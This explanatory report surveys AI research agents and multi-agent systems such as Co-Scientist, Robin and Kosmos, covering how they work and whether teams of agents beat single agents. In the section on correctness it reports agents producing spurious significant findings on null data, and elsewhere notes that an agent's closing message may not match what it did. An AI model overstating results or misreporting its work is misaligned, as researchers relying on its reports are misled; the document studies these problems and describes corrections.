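# AI Agents in Scientific Research: Evidence of Faster Discovery, and the Reliability and Oversight It Requires

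## What is a research agent, and how does it differ from an assistant that answers once?

A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools, and chooses its own next step within a research task. It can search the literature, write and run code, read the output, change course and write up the result, over hours or days, with or without a person watching. Companies and universities have built many such systems since 2024, some of them called "AI scientists". Language models are more familiar as single-shot assistants, which answer a prompt once, and the user reads the answer before anything else happens.

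Research agents and assistants that answer once both run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. To produce an answer, it draws a token from the predicted distribution, adds it to its input and repeats. In *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026), the economists Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich note that the same prompt can give different outputs because the draw is random. They also note that the model's parameters stay fixed during use, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless another program stores it and feeds it back in.

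### One question, asked both ways

A user might ask an assistant whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, a question economists have long argued about, and get a few paragraphs back. They may summarize the debate fairly, or they may contain a wrong figure or cite a paper that does not exist. Either way, the model has not estimated the effect itself, the user can see the whole answer, and no later work depends on it yet.

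Now the researcher puts a dataset in a folder and gives an agent the same question. The model can only produce text, so it names an action in a fixed format, such as running a command. An ordinary program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next action. The agent might first search the literature and look at the columns of the data, then run a regression, another that leaves out some observations, and a third for teenagers alone. When the loop stops, the researcher receives a report with a table and a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect. The report is about as easy to read as the assistant's answer, but it depends on a series of choices, and a mistake in an early one affects all the later steps.

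The harness is the ordinary program that runs the agent and gives it its tools, memory and limits. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best-known examples. A harness can also pause the loop until a person approves the next action, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government. An agent's performance therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a restrictive harness can make a capable model look weak.

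The trace is the record of a run, including its steps, code and outputs. It matters because the model's closing message is also generated text and may not match what the agent did. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the message, such as "I have booked the flight", from the outcome, a booking in the airline's system. If the minimum-wage report describes its estimate as robust to other controls, a reader can check the trace to see whether the agent ran those regressions.

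People usually call a system a workflow rather than an agent if a programmer fixes the order of its model calls in advance. To count as an agent in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), the system, rather than a person, must choose the next action within at least one stage of research. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) places assistants and agents on a continuum and notes that products commonly described as assistants, such as ChatGPT Deep Research, already do some of what agents do. The number of steps a product takes before a person checks its work matters more for judging it than whether it is called an assistant or an agent.

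A multi-agent system consists of several agents that have different roles or tasks and pass work to one another. One might read the minimum-wage literature, another run the regressions and a third referee the draft. All three may be copies of one model with different instructions, and they can work through a shared folder without exchanging messages. Under the definition Reid and colleagues use, they differ from three unconnected runs because each agent can affect what the others do or the information they have.

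### The stages of research

Research has roughly seven stages, though it rarely moves through them in order. Ding and colleagues read the full text of papers on 24 working systems and recorded which stages each one automates. The table totals their counts.

| Stage | In the minimum-wage example | Systems that automate it, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Deciding that employment effects are worth studying | 10 |
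| Literature | Finding and combining earlier estimates | 13 |
| Hypothesis | Proposing that teenagers lose work where adults do not | 15 |
| Experiment | Choosing a comparison group; running the estimate | 15 for design, 17 for execution |
| Analysis | Deciding what the estimates support | 18 |
| Write-up | Drafting the paper | 11 |
| Review | Looking for faults in the draft | 12 |

Coverage is highest in the middle stages of research, where the work is running code and reading numbers. It is lower at the start and end, where someone has to judge which questions are worth asking and whether the answers are good. One person did the classification behind these counts, which mostly concern machine-learning research and stop at June 2026.

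Systems released in the months since then cover more of the research process. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) presents a Google system that goes from a stated problem to a finished paper without human intervention, and *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) presents one that runs from drafting the task to writing the report, either alone or with a researcher. Both accounts come from the systems' builders. Systems called autonomous also tend to start work only after a person has chosen the problem. A person still gives ScientistTwo its problem, and 21 of the 24 systems in the earlier survey had at least one point where a person stepped in, often to supply the topic. In nearly all of this work, the experiments are computer programs. Few of these systems carry out physical laboratory experiments, although an earlier line of machines began with them.

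### From Adam to the language-model systems

Attempts to automate discovery go back to the 1960s. DENDRAL worked out chemical structures from mass spectra, and BACON later found simple laws in tables of numbers. Both relied on data that people gave them. They did not design or run experiments, so they could not check whether their conclusions were wrong.

The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University had running by the end of 2005, formed hypotheses and tested them in its own experiments. Its builders, Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, describe it in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (2010). Adam worked on a narrow problem: biologists knew that certain enzymes act in baker's yeast but not which genes encode them. For each such enzyme, Adam looked up the genes that encode it in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences,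 and treated every match as a hypothesis. It then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to predict that a strain without that gene would grow differently when given a particular nutrient. Robot arms grew the altered strain and ordinary yeast, with and without the nutrient, and plate readers measured the growth. Adam then used a statistical test to decide whether the results supported the hypothesis.

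Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. The team repeated the work by hand for three of these and found support in the literature for six more. Adam also got one wrong. It concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase because strains without the gene grew as that hypothesis predicted. But the gene encodes part of a protein kinase that regulates metabolism, and losing it could produce the same growth pattern. (The gene may do both jobs.) Adam's measurements were sound, but it could not represent this alternative explanation because its model of the cell had no kinases.

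The builders could locate the fault so exactly largely because Adam's hypotheses and predictions were logical statements from the start, which produced a full record as a by-product. King, Liakata and colleagues (2011), in *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, count 9,312 units in this record, nested ten levels deep. A reader can go from the whole investigation down to one gene, then to the test that added lysine, then to a single replicate with more than 300 observations. The drawback was that Adam's scope was narrow, because people had engineered the model, the assays and the range of possible hypotheses beforehand.

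Language-model systems removed that restriction. The AI Scientist, which first appeared in 2024, produces ideas, writes code, runs experiments, drafts the manuscript and reviews it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that it can now also work without human-written code templates. Such a system can take up almost any topic that can be stated in words and studied on a computer. But it states its hypothesis in prose, writes new code to test it, and often relies on another call to a language model to judge the result.

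Of the 24 systems Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release code, but only 38% release execution traces or random seeds (the settings that let someone else repeat a run exactly). The same share report any method for checking that a result is new. This novelty figure is less reliable, since a second coder, working from abstracts, agreed with the first on it only 60% of the time, compared with 90% for released materials. Nine of the systems reportedly feed their results back into the next round of work, but an outside measurement steers that loop in only one of them, a materials-science platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents.

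Some developers are now restoring checks. *YouRA* (2026) describes a ten-stage system that, before drafting anything, compares each prediction with the results of the code it ran. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have updated Eve, Adam's successor, with language models and automated reasoning and used it to study yeast, according to the university's own article, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). Such cases are still scattered. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) acknowledges that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

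### Faster, correct, new

When people say a research agent works, they may mean that it is faster, that its results are correct, or that its results are new. An agent that reproduces a published minimum-wage estimate in ten minutes is fast and correct, but its result isn't new.

A claim that agents speed up research should compare how long it takes, with and without the agent, to reach a result that someone is prepared to rely on. That includes the time people spend reviewing the agent's work as well as the time the agent runs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes how Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), of Purdue University, set groups of agents to work on optimization theory and physical science, mostly with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A run could produce a complete set of research notes from scratch in about a day. After a few weeks they had material for 45 potential papers, which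 they estimate would take them months to review.

Checking whether an agent's finding is correct requires knowing the truth independently of the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated data in which a treatment had no effect, then asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid test should give a significant result on such data about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54% of the datasets and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, and the highest rate among the four agents was 98%. The prompt encourages agents to search for a finding, so these are not error rates for a tightly specified question. False findings like these can occur even when all the code is correct. For example, if an agent looks at teenagers and adults, sees a larger effect among teenagers and reports that one, it may describe its analysis accurately, but the p-value is still misleading because the agent used the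 same data to choose the hypothesis and to test it.

A result is novel only if it isn't already known, and a correct result can fail that test. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a semi-autonomous screening of 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct and 13 meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries. Asking people whether an idea seems new is a weak substitute for searching prior work and then testing the idea. Ding and colleagues describe a blind comparison from 2024 in which reviewers rated a language-model agent's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. When researchers in the same line of work tested ideas in experiments a year later, those rated highly novel did not hold up.

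Good evidence of correctness relies on an external check, a test that doesn't depend on the judgment of the model that produced the result. Adam's growth measurements and the team's repeat experiments by hand were both external checks. The clearest example in mathematics is a proof assistant such as Lean, software that checks every step of a proof written as code. Its core checking program is small enough for people to audit, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. Someone must still check that the formal statement Lean verifies matches the intended claim. In one formalization in kinetic theory, Lean accepted a result that was true only because the class of functions it covered contained only the zero function, and a human reader caught the problem. A proof check also can't show whether anyone had proved the theorem before.

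External checks are much easier to run in some fields than in others. Zitnik contrasts mathematics and program search, where a system can easily test candidates as soon as it generates them, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A favourable score from a simulated reviewer is easy to get in any field, but it is a model's opinion, so the high ratings that Pfister reports from automated reviewers for ScientistTwo's papers are weaker evidence than an independent rerun of the papers' code.

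The minimum-wage question can't be settled by formal proof, and few economists can test it in a laboratory, but rerunning the agent can still help a good deal. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and replay it on many subsamples of the data. They count how often it picks the same analysis when the numbers look favourable and how often it does so overall, then multiply the reported p-value by the ratio of the first frequency to the second. With a ratio of 2, a reported 0.03 becomes 0.06 and no longer passes the usual threshold. In their simulations, this brought the false-positive rate back to near 5%. The method requires many extra runs and assumes that the agent's selection habits are stable. It also doesn't show whether the data and design could have answered the question.

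## How do multi-agent research systems work?

Multi-agent research systems differ mainly in how their agents share findings and how the system chooses ideas to pursue. Google's Co-Scientist makes hypotheses compete in a tournament. FutureHouse's Robin alternates between reading papers and analysing experiments that people carry out. Edison Scientific's Kosmos sends hundreds of agents through a dataset and the literature and collects their results in a shared record. These descriptions come from the systems' builders. The test scores come from models of around early 2025, which newer models have surpassed.

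### Co-Scientist: from a goal to a ranked list

A scientist starts Co-Scientist by typing a research goal. One goal was to find an existing drug that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, along with doses that a laboratory could test on leukaemia cells. A goal can be a single sentence or come with hundreds of papers. The system turns the goal into a list of preferences, constraints and criteria for judging hypotheses. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe to pursue (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*).

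A Supervisor agent then fills a queue with tasks for six kinds of specialized agent. In the published study, all of them ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0, with different instructions.

The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web for papers and builds on what it finds, or it simulates a debate in which the model writes the parts of several experts who criticize and improve an idea. It can also work from assumptions, listing testable intermediate claims and combining them into a full hypothesis.

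The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first discards weak ideas in a quick review that uses no search, then reviews the rest using the literature. In a deeper review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions, breaks those into smaller ones, and assesses each separately. If an assumption turns out to be wrong, the agent judges whether the hypothesis depends on it.

The search tool matters because a model working from memory is evidently a poor judge of whether an idea is new. Gottweis and colleagues gave the Reflection agent a set of ideas that had already been published, which should all have scored low for novelty. The agent gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

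The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that the system can remove duplicates and pair similar hypotheses in the tournament, which the Ranking agent runs. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses from the leading ones by combining two, simplifying one, filling a gap from the literature, or deliberately taking a different direction. It never overwrites the original. Each new version has to compete in the tournament as a separate hypothesis, which protects good hypotheses from bad edits.

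The Meta-review agent summarizes the faults that keep coming up in reviews and debates, and the program appends this summary to the other agents' prompts. Suppose the goal is a drug for ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and 90% of reviews include the criticism that a candidate can't get from the blood into the brain. The summary is meant to ensure that every later review covers this problem. Gottweis and colleagues call this learning, though it only lengthens the prompts and doesn't change the model's parameters. They measured the benefit with a score that is 0.5 for a reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect reviewer. The summaries raised the score from 0.521 to 0.597 on a dataset the team constructed, but only from 0.629 to 0.634 on a public set of science questions.

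The Supervisor tracks how many hypotheses still need review and whether new or evolved ones are doing better, then shifts computing time accordingly, so the agents don't work in a fixed order. It also decides when the run ends. The Meta-review agent then writes an overview of the top-ranked hypotheses, with suggested experiments and the names of researchers who might be worth consulting.

### How the tournament rates a hypothesis

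Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200. To compare highly ranked hypotheses, the Ranking agent writes a debate of several turns about their novelty, correctness and testability, then names a winner. Lower-ranked pairs get a single comparison, which takes less computation. The system compares new and highly ranked hypotheses more often, and usually with similar ones. The longer debates also reduce the effect of the order in which the two hypotheses appear, a known source of bias in model judges.

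If A and B are the two ratings before a match, the standard formula gives A an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

and after the match

new A = A + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. Take a new hypothesis at 1,200 that meets an established one at 1,400, with K at 32, a common value in chess. The newcomer's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the ratings become 1,224 and 1,376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, to 1,192, and the favourite rises to 1,408. An upset counts for more because the ratings had predicted the opposite.

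The winner gains as many rating points as the loser loses, so the pool's average stays at 1,200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. If all of them are poor, the least poor still ranks first. A language model picks the winners, so the rating reflects that model's choices between pairs of texts and can't be read as the probability that a hypothesis is true.

Co-Scientist's builders tested whether the model's preferences track correctness. In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, an earlier account of the system, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used GPQA diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist each question as if it were a research goal, grouped its answers into bands of 50 Elo points, and calculated the share that were correct in each band. Some bands might contain easier questions than others, so they also had Gemini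 2.0 answer every question 32 times on its own and used its success rate as a baseline. Higher-rated answers tended to be correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of questions.

So the ratings are some guide to correctness, at least for questions with settled answers. Whether they are also a guide to the correctness of new hypotheses is much less clear, because a judge that can identify the right option on an exam may not be able to identify a true explanation that nobody has tested yet.

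For open-ended research, most of the evidence of hypothesis quality is the rating itself. Across 203 research goals, the judge rated hypotheses from late in a run higher than those from early on. Gottweis and colleagues interpret this as rising quality, but they also warn that hypotheses may get high ratings for features that have little to do with accuracy or with what scientists want.

In a small evaluation, human experts also compared the outputs of four systems on 11 research goals. They ranked the outputs from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system had produced which. Co-Scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

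People have to write the prompt at the start of a Co-Scientist run and choose among the results at the end. For a search for leukaemia drug combinations, an expert clinician spent less than an hour on the prompt and about three hours choosing candidates. In another part of the leukaemia work, oncologists picked five of the 30 top-ranked drugs for laboratory testing. People can also step in partway through by revising the goal, writing reviews or adding their own hypotheses to the tournament, but the system can run without this. It doesn't carry out experiments, so researchers have to test its proposals and feed any results back in.

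Google has since connected the system to more sources, including ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds, and UniProt, a database of proteins (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google's *Gemini for Science* includes a prototype built with Co-Scientist that attaches clickable citations to its claims. The citations make it easier to check the background to a hypothesis, but they can't show whether the hypothesis is right.

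### Robin: a loop that passes through a laboratory

Robin is a multi-agent system that needs only the name of a disease to start. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Two of its agents summarize the literature: Crow writes short summaries and Falcon writes long ones. A third agent, Finch, analyzes data.

Robin starts by selecting what to test. It writes general questions about the disease, sends them to Crow, and uses the answers to propose ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. For each mechanism, Crow reports on a way to study it in cells and an assay, or laboratory test, that would show whether a drug helps. A language model compares these reports in pairs, and the top-ranked report determines the experimental plan. For macular degeneration, after a review of 151 papers, the plan was to look for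 drugs that help cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear debris.

Robin then reviews the literature again, this time about 400 papers, and proposes 30 existing drugs. Falcon writes a detailed report on each drug, including its drawbacks, and the model judge ranks the drugs in another series of pairwise comparisons.

Robin's ranking method is similar to Elo. It gives each candidate a strength, and a candidate of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. Elo adjusts its ratings after every match, whereas Robin estimates all the strengths together from the full set of results, so the order of the matches doesn't matter. The judge compares all 45 possible pairs of the ten mechanisms. For the thirty drugs, it compares a random 300 of the 435 possible pairs to save time.

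Robin also uses different models to write and judge hypotheses, OpenAI's o4-mini for writing and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for judging. To set the judge's criteria, the team had experts compare some of Robin's drug candidates in pairs, and a third model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, turned their choices into instructions. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice the overlap expected by chance. Some of that agreement was built in because the experts' choices shaped the instructions. When the same pair came up again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts, but it could be repeating the same mistakes.

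At this point Robin cannot continue until people run the experiment. It supplies an outline but not a protocol precise enough to follow at the bench, so scientists had to work out the details, grow the cells and run the assay on the five top-ranked candidates. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells as the debris to be cleared, but the team used fluorescent beads because they were available.

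A scientist then uploads the measurements and specifies the type of analysis. Finch writes code in a notebook, runs it, checks the output and revises the code. It has two tools, one for editing and running the notebook and one for submitting an answer. The analysis involves judgment, such as deciding which signals come from single living cells and which from debris or clumps, and Finch's choices may differ between runs. Robin can therefore launch ten separate analyses of the same data and look for the conclusions they share.

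Repeating an analysis helps with choices that vary from run to run, but it gives little protection against a mistake that most of the runs make. In the second round of experiments, Finch reported that the glaucoma drug ripasudil had increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold. A human analyst found a 1.75-fold increase in the same experiment. The two methods were similar, except that the human analyst also subtracted background signal. Ghareeb and colleagues say this signal was minimal, so subtracting it probably doesn't explain the gap. Both found an improvement, but someone choosing which drug to develop would want to know which figure was right.

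After each round, Robin summarizes the results, may suggest a follow-up experiment, and proposes new drugs. The team tested ten drugs from the second list. The cycle repeats until a person is satisfied with a candidate.

Robin is also only partly an agent. Its builders noticed that it almost always called its tools in the same order, so they rewrote it as a fixed sequence, which FutureHouse (2025) has released as open code. Finch still chooses its own steps within that sequence. The fixed order makes the system easier to predict, but it also limits Robin to problems that fit the sequence of disease, assay and drug.

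### Kosmos: many agents, one shared record

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), some of whom also built Robin, designed Kosmos to take an existing dataset and an open-ended objective. In one run, the data were chemical measurements from mouse brains, and the objective was to explain why cooling protects the brain from injury.

The system works in cycles. In each cycle, it launches up to ten tasks in parallel for data-analysis and literature agents. It adds a summary of every result to a structured record of the run, which its builders call a world model, and then queries this record to plan the next tasks.

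Agents tend to lose track of what they are doing after too many actions, and the builders of Kosmos say this limited how deeply earlier systems could investigate. Kosmos gives each agent one narrow task and uses the record to connect their work, so no single agent has to follow the whole run.

Kosmos's work on the mouse data is an example of how findings pass between agents. An analysis found that the largest changes in the cooled brains were in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. A literature agent then found papers describing how cells save energy in the cold by recycling nucleotides. Kosmos also tested a rival explanation, that the cells were making new nucleotides from scratch, and rejected it more firmly than the data justified. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't settle the question, because the measurements covered how much of each chemical was present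 but not how fast the cells were making it.

A run can last up to 12 hours. The builders measured how a run's output grew over 20 cycles, though one run they report went to 35. An average run includes 166 data-analysis rollouts and 36 literature rollouts, where a rollout is one agent's complete attempt at one task. Together, the rollouts execute about 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers, or roughly 250 lines per analysis rollout and 40 papers per literature rollout.

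At the end of a run, Kosmos writes up its main findings in three or four reports. Every statement cites either a paper or the notebook that produced the result, so a reader who doubts a number can open the code behind it. Tracing every claim takes time, because a single finding typically draws on eight or nine rollouts and includes about 25 claims. The citations help less with interpretation, since a reader still has to judge whether the evidence supports a claim and whether the analysis was worth doing. In the builders' evaluation, statements that interpreted results were the least accurate kind.

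Nobody can steer Kosmos during a run, so people have more to do before and after it. Beforehand, they have to clean, label and normalize the data, keep the dataset under about 5 gigabytes, and avoid raw images or raw sequencing files. How they process the data and word the objective affects what the system finds. For three of the seven findings that Mitchener and colleagues report, early runs on differently processed data had gone in other directions.

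People can also use the input to correct earlier mistakes. In the instructions for a solar-cell dataset, they warned Kosmos that it had previously miscalculated one measure of performance, and told it to use the researchers' own table wherever the figures disagreed. This is a sensible fix, but someone had to spot the error first.

After an autonomous run, experts decide which findings are real and which are interesting. Sometimes they also help shape the final report. With a dataset on Alzheimer's disease, the team thought the report from cycle 8 was more coherent than the one from cycle 35. They wrote new titles and summaries by hand, based on the earlier report, and generated a final version from these and the rollouts of all 35 cycles.

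### Where people have to act

*Nature* published the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin on the same day in May 2026, and Nature Asia reports that both teams expect a scientist always to be in the loop. The scientist mainly chooses among ideas when using Co-Scientist, does laboratory work when using Robin, and prepares data and checks claims when using Kosmos. Outside observers also describe the automation as narrower than some of the builders do. Ghareeb and colleagues describe Robin as automating the key intellectual steps of science, whereas *The more you automate, the less you see* describes it as generating hypotheses but not writing or reviewing papers.

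In most of the built-in checks, one model call assesses the output of another. Robin's laboratory data are an external check, but people have to produce them. Kosmos's notebooks allow an external check if someone reruns the code and considers whether the analysis was the right one.

| | Co-Scientist | Robin | Kosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A research goal in words, with optional papers and constraints | The name of a disease, then laboratory data after each round | A research objective and a prepared dataset |
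| Stages automated | Literature, hypotheses, proposed experiments, review of hypotheses | Literature, hypotheses, outline of the experiment, data analysis | Literature, hypotheses, data analysis, write-up |
| What people must do | Set the goal, choose among the ranked hypotheses, run the experiments and analyse the results | Choose the drugs, work out the protocol, run the experiment, specify the analysis, decide when to stop | Collect and clean the data, set the objective, verify the claims, pick out the findings that matter |
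| Built-in checks | Reviews with literature search, debates, Elo tournament | Ranking by a separate model, repeated analyses of the same data | A link from each statement to code or a paper |

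## Do several agents do better than one?

Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos all use several agents, but a team's good result doesn't show that a single agent would have done worse. In controlled comparisons on the same budget, teams tend to do better than a single agent when the work splits into parts that agents can do separately, and worse when each step depends on the one before.

### Where a gain could come from

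A team of agents might outperform a single agent because it uses more computation. The agents might also divide the labour, with one reading the minimum-wage literature while another cleans the data, or catch mistakes by criticizing each other's work. Only division of labour and criticism are benefits of teamwork, because researchers can also give a single agent more computation by running it several times and keeping the best result.

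Picking the best of several runs can make a large difference, even if no single run improves. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give the example of five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One run picked at random averages 5.4, the better of two picked at random averages 7.1, and the best of all five scores 9. The method works only if something can score the runs reliably, such as a speed test for code or a proof checker.

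A fair test therefore compares the team with the best single agent on the same total budget, a rule stated in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026). The budget can be measured in model calls, tokens, experiments or money, and the choice of measure can determine which side does better. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often give both sides the same number of attempts at a task instead. A team with a planner, an executor and a critic may then make two or three model calls at each step where a single agent makes one.

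Dylan and colleagues instead gave a team and a single agent the same number of model calls to improve their prompts. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance. The team used 1.8 times as many calls per task, and its critic never changed the executor's decision. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might make better use of criticism.

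### AutoScientists against a single agent

The comparison closest to real research comes from Harvard University. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of nine agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, that runs long series of computational experiments. Three analysts propose experiments and the other six agents run them, with no agent in charge. The agents criticize proposals on a shared forum, record failures so that others don't repeat them, and regroup when progress stalls. The paper compares the team with Autoresearch, a single agent using the same model.

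The team and the single agent each tried to improve a program that trains a small language model. In each experiment, an agent changed the program, trained the model for five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and measured how well the model predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The original program scored 0.998. The team reached about 0.978 in 34 experiments, and the single agent took 65 to reach about the same score.

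In a second comparison, both systems started from a program that the team had already improved to 0.9777 over 50 experiments, and both received a list of failed ideas. The team made seven accepted improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730. The single agent made none in 100, and its best attempt scored 0.9783, slightly worse than the starting point.

The total gain was only about 0.5%, and one of the seven improvements was a recalibration of the starting program's score to allow for noise. The counts come from one search by each system, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs. Both systems had the same experiment budget, but the team used more tokens. This comparison is reasonable for a laboratory short of GPU time, but it can't separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of more thinking before each experiment.

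More thinking may not be the whole explanation. The team's first improvement came from changing the order of a normalization step, an idea the single agent never proposed in its 100 attempts. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values.

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the team while holding total computation fixed. Without comments between agents, the team did worse on all four tasks tested. On one of them, predicting how drugs bind to proteins in blood, the correlation with the true values fell from 0.873 to 0.714. This is some evidence that criticism helps. Oddly, on two tasks, agents that shared nothing did better than agents that shared their records but couldn't comment. Either partial sharing can be worse than none, or the scores vary a good deal between runs.

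On a broader set of 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team of agents averaged the 74.4th percentile against human submissions, compared with the 66.1st for the single agent. The standard errors were about 6 and 7 points, so this lead is only suggestive.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT ran a much wider comparison, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team design with the same tools, prompts and token budgets. The strongest models were from the same generation as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one team design, agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs. In the others, agents debated as peers, worked under an orchestrator that assigned and checked tasks, or did both.

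| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team, worst to best design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Workplace software | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Across all the tests, using several agents instead of one changed performance by an average of −0.3%. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations, and an orchestrator could then combine their findings. On web research, the task most like literature synthesis, the best team design did only slightly better than one agent, and agents working independently did much worse.

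Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, because there is less room to improve. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the workplace tasks are an exception. The statistical evidence for the threshold also weakened to what they call a directional pattern after they accounted for multiple testing and for having only six benchmarks.

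Two studies have since tested newer models. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, asked GPT-5.6 models to rebuild programs from a working copy and its documentation, without the source code. Teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much, so the result doesn't show that teams would do better on the same budget.

It does show that helpers were useful for exploring the program and planning. A lead agent that used them only for this, and wrote the code itself, did as well as one that used helpers throughout, at half the cost. Using weaker models as planners gave 47.5% of the gain from a team of only strong models, for 13.9% of the added cost, but using them to write code made the team worse than a single strong agent. On another benchmark, which supplied most of the plan, helpers were most useful for writing code.

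Wang and colleagues compared 100 agents working alone with 100 agents working in ten teams of ten. Both groups used Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, and had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks that software could score, including formal proofs and machine-learning problems. Teammates had no assigned roles and shared findings on a forum. The best team beat the best single agent on 10 of the 12 tasks. On four tasks, Wang and colleagues also tried one team of 100, and the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%.

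A simple formula explains why small teams did best. If attempts have average score μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts should score roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Replacing 100 single agents with ten teams of ten lowers the square root from about 3.0 to 2.1. With the same average and spread, this would lower the expected best score by about 0.9 standard deviations. In one machine-learning task, the standard deviation for single agents was 11.8 points, so the drop would be about 10 points. But teams of ten averaged 79.0 and single agents 52.1, a gain of about 27 points that outweighs the drop. One team of 100 also has a high average, but it makes only one attempt, so there are no others to choose from.

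The same task offers good evidence that working together helped beyond the extra computation. The best of ten separate agents scored 69.1 on average, 10 points below a typical team of ten. This kind of gain can continue over many model calls. In tests of GPT-5 on writing code with machine-checked proofs, *WybeCoder* (2026) found that giving one team more calls was better than starting a second team until about 1,200 calls, compared with about 22 for a sequential agent.

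These results are harder to apply where no program can score the answer. Ten teams might produce ten different estimates of the effect of the minimum wage, and someone would still have to decide which to believe.

### When coordination hurts

Teams of agents did badly at Minecraft planning because its steps depend on one another. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the object. Kim and colleagues describe a team that gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were redundant, and the messages about them used tokens the team needed for planning.

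Passing work on can also lose context. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M a message that another agent receives about C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes.

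Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams of agents on questions that require combining several facts. They used Qwen3, a DeepSeek model and Gemini 2.5, and gave single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens. A single agent generally matched or beat the teams except at the smallest budget, where none of the systems could reason usefully. The margins were small. At 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team design averaged 38.0%.

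The inequality assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context and that the team has no other information. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a project the size of a Kosmos run. Tran and Kiela accept that teams can match a single agent when it uses a long or noisy context poorly.

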